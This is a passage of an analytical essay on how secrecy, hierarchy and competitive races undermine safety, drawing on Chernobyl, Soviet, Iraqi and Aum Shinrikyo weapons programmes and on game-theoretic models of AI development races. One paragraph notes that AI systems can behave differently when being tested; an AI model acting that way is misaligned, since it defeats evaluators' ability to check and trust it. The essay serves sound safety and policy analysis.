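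The IAEA's experts think the rods were probably decisive. They also blame the operators for changing the test as they went along, and the operators did break the 15-rod rule. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed a different part of the explanation, about the flow of cooling water. The operators might still have taken the risk if they had known about the rods. The Soviet commission thought they might not have, and it is hard to believe they would have been so relaxed about the rule if they had known that breaking it could disable the shutdown button.

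### Whether outside experts would have found the faults

In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. They blamed the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear professionals elsewhere endorsed its main points. As with the tainted meat, capable outsiders accepted a false account because the people who wrote it also controlled the evidence.

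The outsiders did better once they had some data, though incomplete, and identified a missing cause in little more than a year. When Western analysts tried to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet data, they found that the official explanation could not account for its size. They suggested that the rods had contributed, and in 1987 Soviet experts acknowledged that the effect existed.

Before the accident, Soviet engineers had already found the worst of the reactors' faults without outside help and proposed remedies. Officials announced the main remedies less than a month and a half after the explosion. The IAEA's experts say that an independent review before the accident would "surely" have revealed the faults, which is probably true. But nobody could make the designers act, so a review would have helped only if the reviewers could also have kept the reactors shut until the designers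 made the changes. The IAEA's experts recommend such a power of approval alongside the review.

The Chernobyl accident eventually made the nuclear industry more open. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, by the World Nuclear Association, which represents nuclear companies, credits the accident with major changes in safety culture and in cooperation between East and West. RBMK stations received redesigned control rods and an additional shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds. The Soviet Union made these changes after an accident that it could not hide and whose fallout reached Sweden within two days.

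### Secrecy as protection against theft

The most serious defence of secrecy is that it also prevents disasters. A thief who copies a dangerous design may take less care with it than its inventor did, and a rival who learns of a breakthrough may rush to match it. Secrecy can also make a site safer. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter XII. The Work On The Atomic Bomb*, a chapter of the official American history of the bomb project, gives both secrecy and safety as reasons for putting the laboratory at a site as remote as Los Alamos.

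The case of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, supports both sides of the argument over secrecy. The army guarded the fence and censored the mail, but the scientists inside talked to each other freely, so Fuchs had a great deal to pass on. Keeping workers at Oak Ridge ignorant did not stop him. Stricter compartmentalisation at Los Alamos would have given him less, but it would also have made the laboratory more like Oak Ridge, where no one could see the danger in a container of green water.

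Some security measures don't limit what staff know. Feynman found that he could pull secret papers out of the bottom of a locked filing cabinet, and that workmen had cut a hole in the fence to avoid walking round to the gate. Better cabinets and a repaired fence would have made theft harder without keeping safety information from any worker. A developer who wants to stop thieves can start with measures like these, and restrict what its staff know only where these fall short.

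How much a safety warning gives away also depends on what the secret is. The engineers at Oak Ridge needed to know how neutrons behave in water, but not how the bomb was designed. At Sverdlovsk, the secret was that the programme existed, so the officers could not have honestly warned the city's doctors without revealing it.

Even when sharing a warning is worth the risk for society, a leader may not think so. Suppose that telling every site about a fault would cut the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%, but raise the chance of a damaging information leak from 2% to 3%. An accident would do 10 units of harm to the leader and 1,000 to society as a whole. A leak would do 100 units of harm to the leader and 500 to society.

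| Who decides | Gain from fewer accidents | Loss from more leaks | Share the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4% of 10 = 0.4 | 1% of 100 = 1 | No |
| Society | 4% of 1,000 = 40 | 1% of 500 = 5 | Yes |

The leader stays silent because the accident would mostly harm other people, while the leak would help the leader's enemies. Whether silence is better for society also depends on the size of the risks. If the leak could put a catastrophic weapon in reckless hands, with a loss to society of 5,000, sharing the warning would lose 50 to gain 40, and secrecy would be safer. Secrecy is therefore justified for some information, such as a complete weapon design, but the case for it is much weaker for the news that a filter was missing or that a shutdown button might not work.

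An AI developer can make the same distinction. It can guard the files that contain a trained model, since a thief could use them to run the system without safeguards. It can still tell other developers that a test failed to detect deception. Some warnings are harder to share, because a precise description of how a system escapes its restrictions could help someone misuse it. Outside checks may matter more for AI than they did for reactors, because AI systems can behave differently when they are being tested.

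A project that hides its existence cannot ask outside experts to examine its systems or warn other developers about a fault without revealing itself. Rivals who cannot see its progress may misjudge it and take more risks, a possibility studied in some race models. Hiding accidents makes the project's safety record look better than it is, even to its own leaders if their subordinates hide accidents from them.

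## How hierarchy filters bad news

The leader of a large project learns about most of its faults from subordinates, who depend on the leader for their jobs and sometimes for their lives. A warning has to pass through several ranks before it reaches anyone with the power to act. If each of four ranks passes on 80% of the warnings it receives, the leader hears about 41% of them (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Good news travels up more easily, so a leader who relies on these reports will think the project is safer than it is.

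### Why people keep quiet

Suppose an engineer finds a fault that has a 5% chance of causing an accident. Reporting it would delay the project, and he would certainly lose 2 units of pay and standing. An accident would make him lose 30. His average loss from keeping quiet is therefore 1.5 (5% of 30), so he says nothing. If the leader doubled the penalty for accidents, that average loss would rise to 3, more than the 2 he would lose by reporting, and he would report the fault. But the leader can punish only the accidents he learns about. If staff can hide a small spill, a harsher penalty gives them more reason to hide it, and the leader loses an early warning.

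Targets have a similar effect. A superior can count kilograms produced and weapons finished, but not accidents that never happened. As Sagan argued, people in large organisations tend to pursue whatever their superiors measure. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), for which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She found that rigid planning, political interference and secrecy led Soviet germ-weapons scientists to focus on following the correct procedures, and sometimes to fake their results. Faked results can also mislead the people responsible for safety, who need to know how a microbe really behaves.

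A leader's rank can keep subordinates from speaking up about a danger, even when it threatens the leader too. This happened in the Nedelin disaster of 1960, which killed the marshal who was rushing a Soviet rocket to launch.

### Loyal subordinates or competent ones

Rulers who fear a coup may not want the most capable people near them. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which Gehlbach, a political scientist, calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, an enemy of the ruler offers the vizier, or chief minister, a reward for joining a plot. If the vizier joins and the plot fails, the ruler executes him. Only a competent vizier can judge whether the plot is likely to succeed.

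Suppose half of all plots are strong, with a 90% chance of success, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. The vizier gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds and loses 20 by joining one that fails.

| What the vizier knows | Expected gain from joining | Joins? |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is strong | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | Yes |
| The plot is weak | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 | No |
| Nothing about its strength | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 | No |

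The competent vizier can tell a good opportunity for betrayal from a fatal one, so he betrays the ruler exactly when betrayal is most dangerous to the ruler. The incompetent vizier stays loyal because he cannot tell the difference. If plots always fail without the vizier's help, a ruler with a competent vizier falls to 45% of plots (half of 90%).

Suppose the ruler values survival at 100 and a competent vizier's better work at 9. He should then hire the competent vizier only if the chance of a plot is below 20%, because at 20% the expected loss (20% × 45% × 100) equals the gain of 9. A secure ruler can therefore hire competent viziers, while a ruler who expects a coup will choose mediocre ones. He cannot easily deter competent viziers with threats, because he already executes traitors.

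Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reasons that able subordinates lose less than others if their ruler falls, because they can expect a successor to employ them.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the viziers paper's two authors, calls the paper's model a "toy model", useful for a rough idea but not for precise forecasts. The model fits some jobs better than others. A physicist who understands reactors does not necessarily know whether a coup will succeed, so a nervous ruler has little reason to avoid good physicists. He has more reason to avoid appointing an able head of the whole weapons programme, who would have a budget, guards and access to the palace. But the head also decides which of the physicists' warnings the ruler hears.

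Saddam Hussein put Iraq's weapons programmes under Hussein Kamel, a former bodyguard who had married one of his daughters. He chose Kamel for loyalty rather than expertise, but Kamel fled to Jordan in 1995 and told United Nations inspectors about the programmes.

### Promising what the patron wants

In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party controlled scientific careers through the nomenklatura, a list of posts that nobody could take up or leave without permission from a party committee. According to the historian Nikolai Krementsov, whom Zilinskas quotes, the Politburo, the party's highest body, approved the president of the Academy of Sciences, regional committees approved the heads of laboratories, and local committees approved even the librarians of scientific institutes. Almost all directors of research institutes were party members.

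A scientist who pleased the party could therefore do great damage. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko used doctored data to convince Stalin that a farming technique would double or triple crop yields. Stalin and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, backed him, and biologists could not openly teach modern genetics until Khrushchev lost power in 1964. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretences to preserve the field. Even so, most Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s did not understand molecular biology. The state was about to order a huge programme to turn altered germs into weapons, and few of its scientists had the training to foresee what the changes might do.

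The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov did more than anyone else to win political support for that programme. He joined the party at 28 and became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Zilinskas thinks he feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind and saw a military purpose as the quickest way to get it funded. In a story that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Several former weapons scientists agreed that he cared little about the weapons themselves. If they were right, the man who made the case for an exceptionally dangerous programme to the leadership wanted the money for other reasons and had nothing to gain by dwelling on the hazards.

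Zilinskas reports many cases in which Soviet military intelligence also gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures for American military strength, which the generals used to get money from the Politburo. A leader who receives such reports will overestimate the danger from rivals as well as underestimate the danger from his own laboratories, and both errors give him reason to spend less on safety.

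Scientists in democracies also exaggerate to win grants, but their competitors can usually point this out without losing their jobs. Many of Lysenko's critics lost their jobs, and some died in prison.

### Iraq's missed deadline

Iraq's nuclear scientists had seen what could happen to a colleague who displeased Saddam. Around 1980 his security services arrested two of the most senior, Hussain al-Shahristani and Jafar Dhia Jafar. The services tortured Shahristani and kept him in prison for more than a decade. They released Jafar after about 20 months, and he went on to lead the effort to build a bomb.

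In a 2016 post about her book on the blog The Page 99 Test, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes a meeting of the programme's senior staff. Two years after promising Saddam a major breakthrough, the programme's scientific leader told his colleagues that they would miss the deadline. The first person to respond asked whether Saddam would hear about it. The group argued for hours in what participants later called the programme's most stressful meeting, and nobody told Saddam.

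Braut-Hegghammer argues that scientists under rulers like Saddam routinely choose what to report and get away with it. Such rulers tend to weaken any institution that might challenge them, so few people can check a laboratory's claims. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist quoted by the Associated Press (2003), similarly wrote that the head of the programme used "blatant exaggeration" when he told Saddam how much bomb material Iraq was producing.

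These accounts are about delays and shortages, not hazards. A hidden delay eventually becomes obvious because no bomb arrives, but a hidden hazard may never be discovered unless it causes an accident. People too frightened to admit they are late would probably also hesitate to admit their work is unsafe, especially if making it safe would take longer. But this is an inference, and some frightened scientists might report a hazard because it gave them an excuse for the delay.

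Fear did not ruin the programme completely. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Some Iraqi physicists told the Associated Press after the 2003 invasion that a bomb had never been a realistic hope. Braut-Hegghammer's view is more convincing, because the physicists had reason to make the programme look harmless, and documents that inspectors seized in 1991 showed serious progress on the design. Iraq was still far from having enough uranium, so Khadduri may also have been right about the exaggeration.

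### The bomb that might go off on the workbench

Sagan uses the claim that Iraq's bomb design was dangerously unstable as evidence against Waltz. The claim goes back to *Building Saddam Hussein's Bomb* (The New York Times Magazine, 1992), which is based on conversations with United Nations officials who had studied the captured documents. The article names none of the inspectors who called the design unstable, one of whom said that a rifle bullet could set the bomb off. According to the article, even a partial explosion would be as powerful as at least 20 lorry-loads of TNT.

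The inspectors had seen the documents, so they are good witnesses to what the design contained, but they were less reliable about the future. The article warned that Saddam was still likely to get the bomb, but according to the Iraqi physicists who spoke to the Associated Press, the programme ended for good in 1991. The article also argued for tougher inspections and export controls, and an alarming description of the bomb strengthened that argument.

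Nothing in it connects the instability to fear of Saddam. Inexperience could explain the fault just as well, although the engineers had gone through five versions of the design. Pressure from above may still have affected their priorities, since Saddam would have been enraged if the bomb failed to explode, while the danger of storing it would have worried mainly its guards.

### Loyalists in the germ programme

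The evidence on Iraq's biological programme is thinner. Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the roundtable published by Eden and colleagues, says that the programme started with fairly strong scientists but that the regime soon replaced them with firm supporters of the ruling Ba'ath Party. In her reply, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames frequent and often violent political interference, interruptions to the work, secrecy and poor organisation.

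Removing experienced scientists would have left fewer people likely to object to filling munitions in buildings without containment. Haste and lack of money could also explain why those buildings were used. Loyal scientists could also be skilled. Rihab Taha had the regime's trust and a doctorate from a British university, and she made her staff practise with less dangerous substitutes.

### Aum Shinrikyo: accidents nobody could mention

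Members of Aum Shinrikyo learned early that someone troubled by an accident could be killed. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that a member accidentally drowned during a ritual exercise in late 1988. Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, feared that the authorities would take an interest, so he had the body burned and the remains secretly disposed of. When the dead man's best friend became disillusioned and tried to leave the cult a few months later, other members killed him.

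Asahara also decided what the weapons programme worked on, apparently with little regard for technical difficulty. He asked his disciples to name the most powerful poison, and after the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election he ordered them to obtain the one a disciple had named. Mice exposed to the product showed no ill effects, but members sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. Either nobody gave Asahara the test results or he ignored them. After more failures, he decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, an explanation that spared both him and his scientists from blame.

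The biological work led to several accidents. One member reportedly fell into a tank and nearly drowned, others exposed themselves while spraying, and several breathed in material meant to cause anthrax. None of them fell ill. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and that if it had, members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it while producing and spreading it. The lack of casualties among members is therefore evidence that the biological work failed rather than that they handled it carefully.

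The cult's nerve gas did work, which made the same carelessness dangerous. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) describes the cult's attempt to assassinate the leader of a rival religious group, which it dates to March 1994. The sprayer on the cult's van malfunctioned and contaminated the men operating it. The cult continued despite the accident, and that June it killed seven people in Matsumoto.

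It is less clear that Aum chose loyal people over skilled ones. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, reports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that secret programmes tend to recruit for loyalty, and that the faults of the Iraqi programme were even worse in Aum. But the head of Aum's biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a doctor. Even so, the cult lacked practical experience with bacteria.

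Loyalty had a clearer effect on who did the dangerous work. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members often didn't know what they were helping to make. The cult could not bring in an outside specialist to check a sprayer. Each crime also made it harder for the inner circle to leave or complain.

Most of this information comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult. Some were on death row and had reason to portray themselves as Asahara's obedient followers, but they had less reason to invent technical failures of their own that made them look foolish.

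### Are badly run programmes too incompetent to be dangerous?

If fear and secrecy make a programme incompetent, perhaps nobody needs to worry about it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research is the best support for this argument. She argues that written instructions contain only part of what scientists need to know. The rest is tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by working together and often cannot put into words. Secrecy breaks up teams and keeps them from learning from one another. For instance, Aum lost some of this knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to the area around Mount Fuji to avoid attention.

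Even the huge Soviet bioweapons programme, with a head start of some 20 years, had achieved only about as much as the American one by the 1960s. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that in its last two decades it failed to produce weapons from genetically engineered germs, and that discoveries at its better institutes did not spread to the others. Freedom from political control was not enough either, since the head of South Africa's programme had plenty of it and used it to enrich himself.

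Hymans objects that the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been different. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the anthrax was still under development, and that an agent becomes a weapon only after its makers have processed it, tested it and found a way to spread it. That definition is reasonable for judging whether a country can attack its enemies. But a leak endangers people downwind long before the weapon is finished, so Hymans has the better argument on safety.

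Poor management probably harms safety more than capability, because failures of capability are easier to see. When a weapon fails its test, the staff try again, but a missing safeguard may cause no trouble for years. A developer also needs to succeed only once to gain a capability, but has to prevent accidents every day. A team whose attempts succeed 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). A plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident on each shift has a 63% chance of at least one such accident over a thousand shifts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

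Programmes can also buy capability from abroad. Iraq obtained foreign blueprints and equipment for enriching uranium, and brought in a foreign expert to repair a machine that developed a fault in 1988. It could have bought safety equipment in the same way, but its staff still wouldn't have felt free to tell Saddam the truth.

How dangerous a programme is depends on its skill at both building and containment. Suppose the chance that it builds something dangerous equals its skill at building, and the chance that it fails to contain the result is one minus its skill at containment. The table compares a programme equally skilled at both with one whose skill at containment is half its skill at building.

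| Skill at building | Chance of disaster if containment is equally good | Chance of disaster if containment is half as good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 49.5% |

Very incompetent programmes, such as Aum's biological work, are fairly safe whether or not containment keeps up with their ability to build. If containment keeps up, the danger is greatest at a middling level of skill and then falls. If it lags behind, every improvement in the ability to build makes a disaster more likely.

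*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Both companies remained among the largest in their industries. These hand-picked examples show that a reckless company can also be competent, though not how often reckless companies succeed.

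Both companies had also built their skills over decades in open industries. A secret AI project might not need to do that if it could copy a capable model that someone else had trained. It would then start with far more capability than its own management could have produced, but its safety would still depend on that management.

### A strict hierarchy that asked for bad news

Strict discipline can also make people follow safety rules. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than 30 years, until 1982. He interviewed the officers who applied to join and insisted that crews follow procedures exactly. He also placed his own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, and they wrote to him directly about problems, so the people responsible for a fault could not hide it from him. The navy says its reactors have never had an accident that harmed people or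 the environment. It lost two nuclear-powered submarines in the 1960s, but apparently not because of reactor accidents.

The Soviet navy was at least as hierarchical, but it had several serious reactor accidents. In July 1961 a reactor's cooling system failed on the submarine K-19, and eight of the men who had worked on the repair died of radiation sickness within weeks. Obedience helped there too, since the men went into the reactor compartment and improvised a way to cool the reactor, but it could not make up for the lack of a backup cooling system.

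Rickover usually went along on a new submarine's first sea trials, so he shared some of his crews' danger, which fits the self-interest argument. But he also answered to Congress, held a post in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and knew that one bad accident could close ports to his ships. A secretive ruler could copy his inspections and private reports, but would have to protect the people who wrote the reports, even when a report embarrassed one of the ruler's relatives.

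## How rivalry changes what a developer will pay for safety

A leader who would die in a disaster, knows the risk and hears every warning may still refuse a safeguard if a rival is close behind. The secure leader in the earlier example gave up 2 units for a safeguard that saved 5 on average. Suppose the safeguard also delays the project, which raises the chance of losing the race by 10 percentage points, and that the leader would lose 40 units if the rival won. The delay adds an average loss of 4 units (10% of 40), so the leader would now give up 6 units to save 5 and refuses the safeguard.

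The safeguard is also worth less if the rival's system could cause the same disaster. Race models express both effects as equations and solve for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no racer would gain by changing only its own choice. Their results differ on how far fear of a shared disaster holds racers back, mostly because their assumptions differ about what happens to a developer that waits.

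### The first model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, set out the model that most later ones respond to, and published it as a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses its precautions once, at the start. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning how fast it could work without precautions. It lies anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
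- s is a team's safety, from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its system would not cause a disaster.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory.
- Δ is the gap in capability between the two best teams.

The team with the highest c − s wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that when μ is higher, a team probably gives up a smaller proportion of its score to reach a given level of safety.

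If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, with the same maximum. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know everybody's capability |
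|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

*Racing to the precipice* finds that a race is more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, a result its abstract calls surprising. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions, and close races are more common than lopsided ones. The result depends on the assumption that each team chooses only once. A team that learns its rival is close therefore cannot propose that both slow down, or speed up later if the rival breaks a promise.

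### The least careful developer sets the pace

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only one system ever reaches the world. Polborn instead lets every developer finish a system, and the most loosely restricted one determines the danger to everyone. Again, N is the number of developers. The other quantities are:

- x is how loosely a developer restricts its system. A higher x makes the system stronger but riskier.
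- F(x) is the chance of catastrophe when the loosest developer chooses x.
- α is how strongly the competition favours the stronger system. If α is 10, a developer whose system is 10% stronger than its only rival's wins 72% of the time.
- π is the value of winning. A catastrophe costs each developer 1, and surviving without winning is worth 0.

A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival is less likely to win and no safer, because the danger depends on the rival's system. It therefore loosens its restrictions until it matches the rival. All developers end at the same level, and the one with the highest π sets that level because it has the most to gain from loosening further. If one developer values winning at 0.1 and another, which fears catastrophe more, values it at 0.001, they take the same risk as two developers that both value it at 0.1.

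A level of x below the maximum can be an equilibrium only if

(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε

The left side measures what the most reckless developer gains by loosening its restrictions slightly. On the right, ε is the survival elasticity, the percentage fall in everyone's chance of survival when x rises by 1%. For example, ε is 2 if a 1% rise in x cuts the chance of survival from 60% to 58.8%.

If two developers value winning a tenth as much as avoiding extinction, N is 2 and π is 0.1. With α set to 10, the left side is 1/4 × 1/1.05, or about 0.238. If the risk of catastrophe equals x, the chance of survival is 1 − x and ε is x/(1 − x). Setting this equal to 0.238 gives x ≈ 0.19.

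The safest equilibrium therefore carries about a 19% risk of killing everyone, including both developers. Each would accept one more percentage point of that risk only if its chance of winning rose by ten percentage points. Each expects to lose about 0.15, but would expect to gain about 0.05 if both kept the risk close to zero. A single developer with the same values would take no risk, since it would win anyway. The risk falls to about 7% when a small lead matters less (α = 3) and rises to about 42% when it matters more (α = 30).

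These figures are best cases, because maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too. A developer gains nothing by keeping its restrictions if a rival has dropped all of its own. Polborn thinks developers would probably settle on the safest equilibrium, especially if they moved in turn and could see each other's earlier choices. He also notes that if loosening restrictions were expensive, a developer with little interest in winning might not match the most reckless one.

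### Whether more rivals make the race worse

Polborn finds that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two rivals. A developer among ten gains less from a slightly stronger system, because it has nine others to beat, but a catastrophe would still kill it. With ten developers and the other numbers unchanged, his condition, which checks only small steps, gives a risk of about 8%. But one of the ten could gain by leaping far ahead of the rest, and the safest level at which no developer would gain from a leap of any size carries a risk of about 14%. Checking larger leaps leaves the risk for two developers at 19%, so having more rivals still lowers the risk, but by much less than the simple condition suggests.

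Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, with μ and e both at 1 and nobody aware of anyone's capability, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Each team expects to win less often, so it has less to lose from an unsafe victory, but a little extra speed helps it as much as before. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. Gan cites a later model, co-written by Polborn, in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. A government could not safely assume that adding competitors to a two-way race would make the developers more careful.

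### When fear of disaster cancels out

The prospect of a worse disaster can fail to make everyone more careful, contrary to what the self-interest argument implies. The finance researcher David Tan shows how in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two developers are close to deploying a powerful system, and each compares going first with going second. Let V be the value of a system that works as intended, q the chance that it does, D the harm a catastrophe would do to each developer, I the cost of deployment, and S the share of V that goes to whoever comes second.

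Payoff from going first = (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Payoff from going second = SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − q)D, appears in both lines, so going first is better whenever (1 − 2S)qV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, q is 50%, D is 1,000, I is 10, and the loser gets nothing. The developer that goes first expects −460, and the second expects −500. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, they would expect −4,960 and −5,000. Going first is better by 40 in both cases. Both developers would prefer that nobody deployed, which would give each of them 0, but Tan assumes that the rival will deploy.

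Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of V in which developers deploy at an expected loss. In this example it runs from 20, where going first becomes worthwhile, to 1,020, where deployment would be worthwhile even without a rival. A larger D raises only the upper end, so it doesn't make developers more willing to race, but more of the races they would have run anyway have an expected loss.

Waiting protects nobody in Tan's race, but nuclear deterrence works differently, as Tan points out. A country that does not strike first keeps the peace and avoids the harm, so Waltz's cautious leaders have something to gain by waiting. D therefore appears only in the payoff from striking. With the same numbers, and with q as the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, striking makes sense only if the prize exceeds 1,020.

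The cancellation is exact only if the two systems are equally safe. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 50% chance of working as intended and its rival's has a 40% chance. Its expected loss from going second would then be 600, so going first would be better by 140 instead of 40. A larger D would widen that gap, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe would have the strongest reason to hurry. A developer would wait if it thought its rival's system was 10 points safer than its own, but people seldom think their own work is the more dangerous.

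### When a developer can stop the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in a report for RAND, found that cooperation can be stable. As Tan describes their model, two players decide before the race begins whether to develop safely or rush. Cooperation is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first.

A simple game shows how both results can be right. Suppose rushing exposes both players to an expected loss of 15, and a player who rushes alone takes 10 from the other. The table gives the first player's payoffs.

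| First player | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −25 |
| Rushes | −5 | −15 |

If the rival holds back, rushing leaves the first player 5 worse off, so the first player holds back too. If the rival rushes, the danger is there either way, and rushing is better by 10 however great the danger is. If the shared danger falls from 15 to 5, rushing against a restrained rival gains 5, so the first player rushes whatever the rival does. A greater danger therefore discourages rushing only when the rival holds back. Tan analyses the case where the rival rushes, and Abraham and colleagues allow for the case where the rival holds back.

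*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each race, pause and start again at any moment, and can see each other's progress. Safety research advances steadily in the background. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, but the danger grows once it goes beyond that. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

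Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it develops at full speed, and b the smaller rate at which its rival's full-speed development reduces them. If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(a − b). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)a, because its rival keeps taking business from it at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the effective hazard, a rate that summarises how dangerous it would be to start racing when safety research has kept up with development.

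If a is 40% a year, b is 30%, and safety research moves at half speed, the two amounts are 5% and 20% a year.

- Below 5%, the danger is too small to make slowing down worthwhile, and only racing is an equilibrium.
- Between 5% and 20%, the firms may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above 20%, racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

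Great danger therefore restrains these firms, even though they care only about their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. But if the leading system is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader may keep racing even when the danger is great, because waiting for safety research to catch up would cost too much.

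In this model, the leader's own system is the source of the danger, so slowing down makes the world safer immediately. Neither developer in Tan's model can do this. The leader can also speed up again if the rival catches up, and the firm in second place still earns money. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the race and the loser gets almost nothing.

| Model | What happens if a developer waits | What the loser gets | Effect of a greater shared danger |
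|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival deploys anyway | Almost nothing | None on the decision to deploy |
| Abraham, Kavner and Moon | The rival may wait too | Less than the winner | Can make restraint stable |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The leader reduces the danger and can resume later | Continuing profits | Rules out racing in all circumstances |

In Tan's formula, the incentive to go first depends heavily on the winner taking everything. If the loser received half of V, nobody would gain by going first. In the numerical example, the loser would have to receive 49.5% of V for the developers to wait until deployment was worthwhile for both together. A hostile developer is unlikely to offer its target such a share, and the target would be unwise to rely on the promise if it did.

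Which model fits better depends partly on how AI develops. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are more realistic if capabilities grow gradually and several firms continue to profit. Tan's are more realistic if one system could give its owner lasting control over everyone else. The same race could also move from one model to the other as systems become more powerful. Fudenberg and Koh also find that when the danger grows as systems outrun safety research, an impatient leader is more inclined to race because it gives little weight to the more dangerous years ahead.

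### What rivals can see

Firms can hold back together only if each would notice the other speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, L, between building a system and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. If safety research slows a firm to half speed (g = 1/2) and the delay is one year, the lead equals half a year of full-speed work.

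At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if firms can't hide their progress for too long. This example uses the same growth rates as before, discounts future profits at 20% a year, and holds the danger constant once systems go beyond what safety research can handle. If that danger is 6% a year, restraint fails when firms can hide their progress for more than about five months. At 10% a year, the limit rises to about 2.4 years. Below 5%, restraint fails even with full openness, and above 20% it can last no matter how long firms can hide their progress.

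This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but their teams can react to what they learn only by cutting precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other continuously, and the threat of a renewed race deters cheating. Together, the two results suggest that revealing how close a race is could do harm if no one has a way to respond to cheating.

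Tan expects openness to make a race safer early on but more dangerous near the end. Early on, a leader that knows from reliable monitoring that its rival is years behind has time to test properly. Near the end, a developer that sees it is about to lose might rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

A secretive developer gives up the benefit of the calm period. Even if it holds back out of self-interest, its rivals cannot see this, so they have less reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased systems.

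### Competing for the prize and ignoring harm to others

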